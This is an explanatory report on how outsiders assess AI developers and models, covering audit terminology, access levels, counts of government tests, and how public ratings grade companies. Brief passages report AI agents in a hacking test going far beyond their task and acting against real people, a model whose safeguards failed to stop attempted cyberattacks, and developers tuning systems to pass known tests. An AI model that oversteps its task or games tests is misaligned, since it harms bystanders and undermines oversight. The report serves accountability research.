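# Independent Assessment of AI Developers and Their Systems: Coverage, Methods and Disclosure

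## What counts as an independent assessment?

Independent assessment of AI is the examination of AI developers and their models and systems by organizations that the developers do not own or control. The assessors include research nonprofits, consulting firms, academic groups and government institutes. Some grade companies on what they publish. Others run experiments on a model, often shortly before its release, or read a company's internal safety evidence and judge whether it supports the company's conclusions. Most of this work concerns frontier developers, the companies whose general-purpose models are among the most capable available. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines these as models no more than a year behind the best, while laws and other studies use different cutoffs.

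Independent assessment of AI is a recent practice. At the start of 2024, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, found no widely adopted norms for auditing AI and noted that developers mostly tested their unreleased models themselves and chose what to disclose. By September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia had signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The pledge is voluntary. It is also loosely worded, since auditors and evaluators do different jobs and either could assess a whole company or one product.

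### Who assesses, and what they assess

When developers test their own models, however carefully, that is self-assessment. They can also pay someone else to do the testing. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, engaged the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026 to test its models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic funds that work directly. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that also examines Anthropic's models, says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Governments have assessors too. Britain's AI Security Institute has built up a testing team since November 2023, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation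 and Science (2026) brings together nine countries and the European Union to work on shared methods.

Accenture and METR both count as independent under the definition above, because Anthropic neither owns nor controls them. This is a low bar, since money and friendship can also bias an assessor's judgement. A fair description of an assessment therefore states the assessor's financial and other ties separately.

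Assessments differ in what they examine as well as in who conducts them. Some examine a model, which is the trained network alone, while others examine a system, which is the model together with its standing instructions, filters, tools and other software. If a chat product refuses a question about nerve agents, the model may be unable to answer, it may be able to answer but decline, or a filter may have stopped the question before it reached the model. A tester who sees only the refusal cannot tell which of these happened, and a result for the system does not carry over to the model alone.

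Assessors can also examine a whole company. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the nonprofit METR, examines the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, which tests of public products would not have covered. An assessment can also be limited to a single claim. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reviews only the claim that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. A headline saying that outsiders have assessed a company may therefore refer to a review of only one section of a document.

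### Measuring and confirming

Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation from verification. Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises the properties of a model, a system or the organisation operating it, such as counting how many of a hundred hacking exercises a model can solve. Verification means confirming a specific claim, commitment or property, such as a company's statement about how much computing power it used in training. Assessment is the general term for work that involves either or both.

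Verification means checking a company's claims, so a company can make it easy to pass by claiming little. If a company says only that it thought about safety before release, an outsider can confirm the statement but learns little by doing so. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to hold companies to laws and good industry practice as well as to the companies' own claims.

The term "audit" causes the most confusion because it has both a broad and a strict sense. Casper and colleagues use it for structured evaluations that aim to identify risks and improve transparency, which would include a week of careful prompting by outsiders. Brundage and colleagues define it more strictly, as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.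 The stricter definition is more useful, provided that the auditor also states an assurance level, meaning how much confidence the conclusion deserves.

### What developers publish about themselves

Much of what assessors read comes in three types of document, all written by the developer.

A safety framework is a company's policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual procedure in two stages. Staff first check whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, they apply safeguards, test how well these work, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold is the ability to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate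 science degree. The company's listed safeguards for this threshold are conversation filters, access controls for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and protection against model theft. The policy's table also includes recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own, so an assessor has to check which column a statement comes from.

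A system card accompanies a model and reports its abilities, its safeguards, and the tests run by the developer and sometimes by outsiders. The card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Claude Mythos*, has separate sections on hacking ability, general capabilities and testers' impressions, as well as material on whether the model behaves as its makers intend. Even long cards can lack important detail. NPR found that they often include little information about how the developer arrived at a result.

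A risk report goes further than a system card and makes an argument. Under Anthropic's policy, it must set out how the company's models could cause catastrophe, the evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk, and why the company believes the benefits justify that risk. Unlike a system card, which accompanies a release, a risk report covers the company's position at a given date. Anthropic promises one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports covered. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the added transparency but observes that such reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

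### One release, three assessments

An imaginary example shows what outsiders can do with this material. A company called Northlake is about to release a model called Heron. Northlake has promised in its framework to add extra safeguards to any model that could significantly help a science graduate make a biological weapon. It concludes in its risk report that Heron is below that threshold.

A public rating is a grade or score that rests mainly on documents anyone can read. For example, a rating organisation collects Northlake's framework, system cards and policies, sends the company a questionnaire, and gives the material to a panel of experts, who award a C+. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine real companies in a similar way, using 37 indicators that range from whistleblowing rules to tests for dangerous capabilities. Five of the companies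 answered its survey. Northlake's customers can use the rating to compare its declared practices with those of its rivals, but they learn very little about Heron, which the raters may never have used. Some ratings, including the Future of Life Institute's, do include scores from shared public test sets.

In external testing, outsiders run tests on a model or system before or after release. A biosecurity group, for example, receives Heron for a week before the launch. Its scientists give two hundred laboratory problems to the finished product, which refuses most of them. They then give the same problems to a version without the filters or the training to refuse, and it outscores human specialists on a third of them. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists other methods, including automatically marked questions, tasks in which the model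 acts as an agent over many steps, probing by human experts, and trials that compare people working with and without AI help. The biosecurity group's results cover only those problems, those two versions and that week. They cannot show whether Northlake will keep the filters running. The AI Security Institute treats its own results as a snapshot, and considers the science too immature for a test to certify that a system is safe.

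A third team reads the unredacted risk report and the logs of Northlake's experiments to check whether the evidence supports the sentence about the threshold. The team finds in the logs that Northlake ran its biology tests on an earlier version of Heron, a month before training ended. The sentence may still be true, but Northlake has not shown that it is. This is an evidence review, which reviewers can do without prompting the model. It is also an audit if the team works systematically against stated claims or standards and states its level of assurance. METR reached a similar finding about the automated-research claim. After seeing non-public material, it judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

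All three teams could do faultless work and leave Northlake with a passable grade, an alarming test result and an unproven claim. These findings are compatible because each team addressed a different question. Not all outsiders who work with a developer are there to check something. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessors who confirm a developer's work, or challenge it with their own methods, from specialists who design a test because the developer lacks the expertise or staff. These specialists can greatly improve the evidence, but someone else still has to judge whether it is good enough.

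### How much the assessor may see

The biosecurity group learned more from the version without filters than from the finished product, but it needed Northlake's consent to obtain that version. Casper and colleagues distinguish four levels of access.

| Access level | What the assessor gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs only | A tester writes prompts and scores the replies |
| Gray-box | Some inner workings | A tester also sees the probability of each candidate next word |
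| White-box | Everything in the model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the freedom to train it further | A tester retrains the model briefly to find out whether a dormant skill surfaces |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, logs, data and staff | A reviewer reads internal test results and questions the people who ran the tests |

The last row of the table is a different kind of access, not a higher level of the access in the rows above. Someone with every company document but no connection to the model cannot test it, and someone with the weights may not know how the developer decided to release them. Definitions vary slightly, as Brundage and colleagues include training data in white-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as outside-the-box access. Some developers publish their models' weights, which gives outsiders white-box access without having to ask,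 though they may still know nothing about the company's internal records. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by contrast, Anthropic supplied drafts of its report with and without redactions, which is fairly deep outside-the-box access.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any auditor should have at least black-box access. This access yields concrete evidence about the particular system under examination, and a tester can ask a machine the same question a thousand times, which nobody could do with the managers who make a firm's hiring decisions. Casper and colleagues accept that querying is useful but stress how much it misses. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so testers rely on their own judgment about which ones matter. They miss rare failures, and a developer who knows the test in advance can correct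 the system's answers to it and leave the fault in place.

Time and background information also matter. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), black-box testers with limited disclosures and very little time will probably find only obvious vulnerabilities, which may be enough for a minor update to an existing model. Black-box access is necessary, but for a powerful new model it is not sufficient. A result such as "the testers found no serious problem" therefore means little unless the reader knows what access the testers had.

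### Why outsiders, when insiders know more

Developers earn money by releasing models and also decide whether those models are safe to release. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure this can put on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Even a team acting in good faith can talk itself out of its doubts if it is close-knit, and outsiders who have worked with several companies may recognise a problem that the team has never seen.

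Publishing everything would not remove the need for independent assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Much of the rest means little to readers without technical training, so someone has to read it on the public's behalf. There is some evidence that independent assessment also changes products. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that found safety problems, which the developers then fixed.

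But the people who built a system usually know it best. The Frontier Model Forum points to internal teams' deep knowledge of their systems and development processes, and holds that outside assessment can complement their work but not replace it. Its members have an interest in that conclusion, but they are probably right that an outside assessor with only a login and a few days will miss things the staff know from months of training the model. Even if the staff are best placed to produce the evidence, people outside the company still need a reason to believe their account, and the evidence is of limited use to the public if only the company can vouch for it.

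Anthropic describes embedded evaluators as outsiders with access comparable to an employee's, who can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk directly to staff. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving such access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. The stated aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about the company's systems. No standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

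## How many AI developers and systems have been independently assessed?

Twenty AI developers received a grade in at least one of three public ratings published between 2025 and July 2026. Five companies have agreed to let the US government test their models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had evaluated over thirty models by December 2025, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than forty evaluations by May 2026. These counts cannot be converted into a percentage of the whole industry, because no complete register of AI developers or their systems seems to exist. The research group Epoch AI keeps a dataset of AI companies, but it does not cover all of them. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* explains that there are no formal criteria for entry, and the group gave priority to companies that have models near the frontier or matter most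 commercially.

### Coverage as a fraction

Any statement about coverage needs a named group and a named kind of assessment. If assessors have examined *A* of the *N* members of a group, then

coverage = *A* / *N*

This formula counts a start-up with a thousand users the same as a company with a billion. A weighted version gives each member a weight *w*, such as its number of users or the computing power it spends on training:

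weighted coverage = (sum of *w* over the assessed members) / (sum of *w* over all members)

If every weight is 1, the two formulas give the same answer.

Suppose a market has ten AI developers with 1 billion user accounts between them. Northlake has 600 million, Eastmere has 300 million, and eight small developers share the remaining 100 million. If outsiders have tested models only from Northlake and Eastmere, coverage is 20% by number of developers (2 of 10) and 90% by user accounts (900 million of 1 billion). Both figures are correct, but Northlake would probably prefer to publicize the higher one.

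Now suppose one of the eight small developers, Quill, is training a very large model that it has hardly begun to sell. Northlake uses 50% of the market's training compute, Eastmere 20%, Quill 25% and the other seven 5% together. Coverage by compute is then 70%. Quill barely affects the user-weighted figure, although it may be about to release the most capable model in the market.

The best way to weight developers when measuring coverage depends on the harm in question. Weighting by users is reasonable for bad medical advice, because the damage grows with the number of conversations. It is less suitable for help with building a weapon, because even if the assessed developers had 90% of users, a single obscure developer outside that group could be enough to cause the harm. Weighting by computing power is better in that case, but still rough, because some developers build more capable systems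 than others with the same computing power. Naming the most capable developer that nobody has assessed may be more useful than giving any percentage.

It is also hard to find the data needed to weight developers by users or compute. Companies count their users weekly or monthly, many people use several products, and nobody can count the people who run a downloadable model on their own machines. Compute is no easier to measure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for disclosing basic facts about their models, a category that includes size and architecture. Counting developers is therefore the only way outsiders can measure coverage with much confidence.

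### Whom the public ratings grade

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in July 2026: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. To choose them, its staff started from the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a website where people vote on which competing model gave the better answer. They then considered whether each company was still investing in frontier systems, and made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in advanced research.

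Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), working with researchers at MIT and Princeton, scored thirteen companies on transparency in December 2025. They included IBM, Writer, the Israeli company AI21 and the image-generation company Midjourney, none of which the Future of Life Institute grades. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers gathered the information themselves for the six that did not. According to Stanford CRFM, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. If the seven that submitted reports make up that 30%, the team must have contacted about 23 companies, roughly ten of which received no score.

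A third list comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit specialising in risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the twelve developers that had published the safety frameworks they promised at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. The list therefore includes companies that other raters tend to leave out, such as Cohere in Canada, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Naver in South Korea.

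Because of this rule, the study gave no score to six other companies that made the promise in Seoul and then published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). A company could therefore avoid a poor grade by staying silent. On the study's scale, a practice that a company never mentions earns 0%, and giving these six companies zero would lower the median from 18% to 13.5%. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026.

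The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* covers far more companies, but in much less depth. It reviews 200 technology companies, including chipmakers, telecoms operators and consumer platforms. Of these, 77 had published AI principles, 24 had explained how they govern AI internally, and none had shown that it carried out comprehensive human rights impact assessments of its AI systems. The review mostly checked whether certain statements existed, and it didn't test any models. Adding these companies to a total of "assessed" AI companies would make the total ten times larger but give the public almost no more information about safety.

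### How many models governments have tested

Government institutes count models or tests, while the ratings count companies. The British total of over thirty comes from AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, and covers the institute's first two years. Until then, AISI had shared its results mainly with government and the developers, so the public could not have found this total by counting published reports. AISI has since published tests of models including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

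The US total of more than 40 evaluations comes from *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Some of the evaluations were of leading models that had not yet been released. NIST did not break down the total by model or developer.

Adding the two totals does not give the number of models that governments have tested, because the American figure counts evaluations, and one model can go through several. The institutes also jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, so some models may be in both totals. The number of different models tested could be anywhere from little more than thirty to more than seventy.

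The models also come from few developers. Before May 2026, CAISI evaluated models under agreements with only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. They were the only developers giving the American programme access before release until Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that month. CAISI had also tested Chinese models that were already public, including DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, as it reported in its evaluation of the latter.

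A testing agreement makes tests possible but does not show that any particular model has been tested. Neither does the White House pledge that NPR reported in September 2026. Its signatories include Meta and Nvidia, which are not among the five companies with American testing agreements and should not be counted as assessed just because they signed the pledge.

Even a completed test may be narrow. In the joint test of Kimi K3, CAISI (2026) and its British partner looked only at hacking ability. The way the model was hosted meant they could run only some of their usual tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 still counts as one tested model, the same as a model that specialists had tested for a month with its safeguards switched off would.

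Coverage can also go down. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone well beyond their task and taken action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests of this kind and could not resume most of its evaluation work until the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI's access to new models was also in doubt. In a letter published in September, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The press reported that month that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. By October, AISI was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access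 to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, though the minister did not name every model.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. A company can therefore stay on a list of tested developers because last year's model was tested, even if its newest model was not. In the United States, outsiders cannot check which models the government plans to test, because the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

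### Where the lists overlap

The 25 developers here are those covered by the three ratings, the companies that broke their Seoul promise, and Moonshot, whose models both governments have tested. This is not a complete list of developers, but it shows how assessments cluster. A developer with an empty cell in the last column may still have been tested, since the institutes keep many results private. The White House document refers to xAI as SpaceXAI.

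| Developers | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Stanford CRFM, December 2025 | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Reported government testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | UK and US, including before release |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | UK tests; US agreement |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | US agreement |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| DeepSeek | Yes | Yes | No | UK and US, after release |
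| Alibaba, Mistral | Yes | Yes | No | |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | No | UK and US, after release |
| Amazon | No | Yes | Yes | |
| AI21, IBM, Midjourney, Writer | No | Yes | No | |
| Microsoft | No | No | Yes | US agreement; UK partnership |
| Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia | No | No | Yes | |
| Moonshot | No | No | No | UK and US, after release |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | No | No | No | |

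The three ratings contain 34 entries covering 20 companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI appear in all three, accounting for 15 of the entries, while eleven companies appear in only one. A new rating of AI companies will probably give the public more information about companies that already have several grades, and it may not add any developers to the total.

Moonshot is the most surprising omission from the three ratings, because CAISI judged its Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release in November 2025. Five months later, the Future of Life Institute chose which companies to rate and kept DeepSeek, which by its own account no longer had a top-ten model.

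The table also depends on which companies count as developers. Epoch AI classifies Microsoft and Amazon as cloud computing companies and Nvidia as a semiconductor company, while SaferAI grades all three as developers with their own safety frameworks. Either choice is defensible because these companies do several kinds of business.

### The same assessments over different groups

The next table compares two groups of companies on the same assessments. One column counts the companies that the Future of Life Institute graded, and the other counts those with an American agreement on testing before release.

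| Group | Members | Graded by the Future of Life Institute | US testing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The major frontier labs as The Next Web counted them, May 2026 | 5 | 4 (80%) | 5 (100%) |
| Companies in the AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 9 | 9 (100%) | 4 (44%) |
| Companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | 13 | 8 (62%) | 4 (31%) |
| Companies that Stelling and colleagues name as having promised a framework in Seoul | 18 | 7 (39%) | 5 (28%) |
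| The pooled list of developers | 25 | 9 (36%) | 5 (20%) |
| Technology companies checked by the World Benchmarking Alliance | 200 | At most 9 (4.5%) | At most 5 (2.5%) |

The same five agreements cover all of one group and at most a fortieth of another. The 100% figure is the most doubtful, because its group consists of the companies that signed. The Next Web justifies this grouping by saying that the five account for the vast majority of frontier development worldwide. That may well be close to the truth if measured by spending on computing power, but it is harder to defend if measured by what the models can do. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well on hacking tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier, which is well within the one-year lag that Brundage and colleagues allow a frontier model. Hacking is only one ability, but this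 evidence gives DeepSeek and Z.ai a good claim to be counted as frontier developers. Four in nine is therefore probably a fairer figure for this group than five in five, or four in ten if Moonshot is included.

Another way to decide which developers to count is by training compute. A common threshold, which also appears in European law, is 10^25 arithmetic operations. This criterion would not depend on a company's fame or its willingness to publish policies. But so many developers don't disclose the size of their models that any count has to rest largely on estimates. A fixed threshold also admits more developers every year as computing power gets cheaper. Coverage would therefore fall even if assessors did as much work as before, partly because the count would come to include models far behind the frontier.

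The signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are an easier group to define, because there is a record of who signed. Companies that sign agree to obtain independent external evaluations, at least when they can find qualified assessors. According to Brundage and colleagues, Meta and the Chinese developers were notable non-signatories as of January 2026. Coverage would therefore look better among signatories than across the industry, partly because the group excludes companies that outsiders have trouble examining.

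At the other extreme, the count could include everyone who publishes a model on Hugging Face, a website where anybody can upload one. These publishers include large companies, university groups and hobbyists who have made small changes to somebody else's model. Even if only 10,000 of them counted as developers, the twenty companies with a public rating would be 0.2% of the total. This percentage would be a poor measure of danger, because most uploads are small models or near-copies. It would still have some meaning, since a small change can remove a model's safeguards.

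### Who is missing, and why

A shortage of assessors explains much of the pattern. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised safety evaluators for frontier AI probably employ only a few hundred people full-time. Assessors cannot examine everyone, so they choose based on the expected risk and how much they would learn. AISI, for example, says it chose to test DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 because each was a candidate for the best hacker among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

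But the policy has two weaknesses. First, assessors need to know which models are the most capable, and rankings such as Arena's cover only models that the public can use. If a company keeps its best model for internal work, that model will not appear there. Second, the followers may be only four to seven months behind the leaders. An ability that alarmed testers at a well-examined company in January may then turn up by late summer at a company that nobody has examined. Even if the first company has added safeguards by then, the second may not.

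#### Chinese developers

In the pool of 25 developers, 12 of the 13 American companies and five of the six from outside the US and China have at least one public rating, but only three of the six Chinese companies do. The true gap is probably wider, because the pool comes from English-language sources, which are likely to overlook Chinese developers. Even fewer Chinese companies take part in their assessments. Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026, but Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not.

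In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside tests of Chinese systems before release. The closest since then is the British and American test of Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their findings in between, on 23 July. The timing mattered because a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, and the institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. According to CAISI, in one of ten attempts the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It was still well behind the best American models.

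Tests may also take place in China without being reported abroad. Shanghai AI Lab's risk framework, for instance, mentions third-party auditing, but Brundage and colleagues regard such efforts as exceptions and could not tell whether they involve much non-public information.

Several obstacles keep foreign assessors out. China requires security assessments and government approval before important data can leave the country, and American rules restrict the flow of AI data and technology to China. Assessors may not speak the language or understand how a company works, and neither government is keen to let people from a rival country study its leading AI firms.

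Open weights partly solve this problem, since outsiders need no permission to test DeepSeek's or Z.ai's models. As a result, some Chinese models have had a fair amount of testing, while their developers remain largely closed to outsiders. Proposed audits may not close this gap either. Brundage and colleagues designed their proposed audit system mainly for closed models, and they say only part of it applies to open ones.

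#### Smaller and regional developers

Mistral is the only European company on the Future of Life Institute's list, and it is included because of a rule requiring at least one company per continent. The rule does not help a second European developer, or one in Africa or South America, get onto the list. Cohere, G42 and Naver each received their only grade because they had written a safety framework, which is the document SaferAI graded. Both lists would leave out a developer that is important in its own country but has no top-ranked model and no published framework.

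Cost is likely to keep many developers from being independently assessed. Auditing takes money and staff time however efficient it becomes, and Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones bear the expense while the public stays exposed to risks from the rest. Small developers may also be overlooked because outsiders with limited time would usually rather study a famous model.

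#### Companies that build on other people's models

Most companies that sell AI products did not train the models those products use. Epoch AI leaves such companies out of the first phase of its dataset, citing the search company Perplexity as an example. Brundage and colleagues also exclude them, on the grounds that a safety improvement in one widely used model carries over to the many products built on it. They also argue that an audit of a company that builds on another developer's model can be fully credible only if someone has audited that model.

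This is a good argument about where to begin, but it does not show that the products themselves are safe, because a company can take a well-tested model, give it new instructions and connect it to its customers' email. The boundary between frontier developers and companies that build on their models is also unclear. Under the same paper's definition, a company becomes a frontier developer if it significantly extends what a frontier model can do, for example by training it further or adding tools. Some makers of coding assistants and other AI agents may already meet that definition without having trained a model from scratch, and a list of developers based on who trains models would miss them.

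Nobody has counted these products, and there is no reliable count of how many have been assessed, so the share assessed is unknown. Of the lists above, only the World Benchmarking Alliance's includes companies that mainly use AI in other services. Two of the best known of these companies, Spotify and Uber, had not published any AI principles.

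## How do public ratings grade developers, and what do the grades show?

Public ratings give almost every AI developer a low mark. The highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index was a C+. The average score in Stanford's December 2025 transparency index was 41 out of 100, and SaferAI gave no company's safety framework more than 34%. These marks can't be compared directly, because the institute's panel judges how responsibly a company behaves, Stanford's team counts how much it discloses, and SaferAI's researchers assess what it has promised in writing.

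### A panel judges conduct

Staff at the Future of Life Institute collect evidence about each company for the AI Safety Index under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Some indicators are simple facts, such as whether a company publishes its chatbot's standing instructions. Others are scores on public test sets or summaries of news reports. For the 2026 edition, the staff gathered material up to 3 June and added the companies' survey answers.

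Seven outside experts then graded the companies, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, founding dean of a Beijing institute for AI safety. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much each indicator within a domain mattered. They graded against absolute standards, so all nine companies could have earned an A. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. As a result, the four indicators on existential safety, which concern preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

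Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta scored 1.32. The other five companies scored below 1, with Mistral lowest at 0.33 (F). The best grade for existential safety was a D+. The panel noted that none of the companies had run trials of how much the graded models help people who want to cause harm, and that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy.

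Readers can roughly check an overall score from the published letters. On the American scale that the institute uses, A is 4.0, B is 3.0, C is 2.0, D is 1.0 and F is 0, and a plus or minus moves the value by about 0.3. Anthropic received a C+ for risk assessment, B- for current harms, B- for its safety framework, D+ for existential safety, B for governance and B+ for information sharing:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 15.3 / 6 = 2.55

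Anthropic's six letter grades average 2.55, but its published overall score is 2.66. The gap arises because each letter covers a range of scores, and the institute seems to round down. Anthropic's 2.66 appears as a C+ (2.3), although it is much closer to a B- (2.7). If a C+ can stand for anything from 2.3 to just under 2.7, and the other letters work the same way, Anthropic's six grades fit any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90. Mistral's grades average 0.12, but its published score is 0.33, so an F evidently does not always mean zero.

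Letter grades can also make a tiny change look important. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026, which lowered its grade from C+ to C in the institute's table (the accompanying text still gives 2.28 as a C+). If four experts graded OpenAI in one domain and one of them changed a B to a C+, the domain score would fall by 0.7 / 4 = 0.175 and the overall score by a sixth of that, or about 0.03, enough to account for the whole drop. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

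The panel grades strictly partly because of who sits on it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panellists share its concerns. A strict panel probably lowers every company's grade more than it changes their order. But two information-sharing indicators come close to measuring agreement or cooperation with the institute. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, and the other is whether it answered the institute's survey.

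### A count of what companies disclose

Stanford's index relies much less on judgement. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 100 indicators, each worth one point, with no half points. 34 indicators concern what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in almost any clear terms. It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

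Developers earn points for disclosing information, whatever it shows. IBM earned a point by publishing its model's scores on tests for harmful behaviour, and worse scores would have earned the same point. A company can sometimes earn a point by saying that it lacks the information and naming the business that has it, such as a cloud provider that knows how much electricity the training used.

Two team members separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then received its provisional score and could correct or add to its answers. This stage raised scores by 9.7 points on average, and by 19 for AI21. Google and OpenAI finished only six points apart, so the effort a company puts into its reply can easily change its rank.

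The average final score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. The averages by subject show where the whole industry discloses little.

| Subject | Average share of points earned |
|---|---|
| Size, languages and content of the training data | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and environmental cost of training | 26% |
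| Who uses the model, and in which products | 29% |
| Where the training data came from | 31% |
| Risks, and tests for them | 32% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| Safeguards for products built on the model | 75% |

Companies tend to publish information that helps them sell their models or protects them in court. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only four published risk tests when they released the model. Ten disclosed none of the key facts about environmental impact. No company reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model, so customers cannot tell whether a model scored well because it is capable or because it had memorized the answers.

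Wan and colleagues suggest that companies facing copyright lawsuits are reluctant to describe their training data, and that those spending heavily on computing power may regard the details as a competitive advantage. However, IBM earned all 34 points for the inputs to its model, so no general obstacle prevents disclosure. But IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, and a company with a much more expensive model may have more to protect.

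### A reading of written promises

SaferAI graded only safety frameworks, scoring each on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. A score of 100% on a criterion represents exemplary practice, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), which covered an earlier edition of the ratings. The researchers took their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and expected low scores, since AI companies have had far less time to develop such practices. They gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "we may consider". They published their reasons for every score, so a company can point to any sentence it thinks they misread.

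Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, but that result still warrants some caution.

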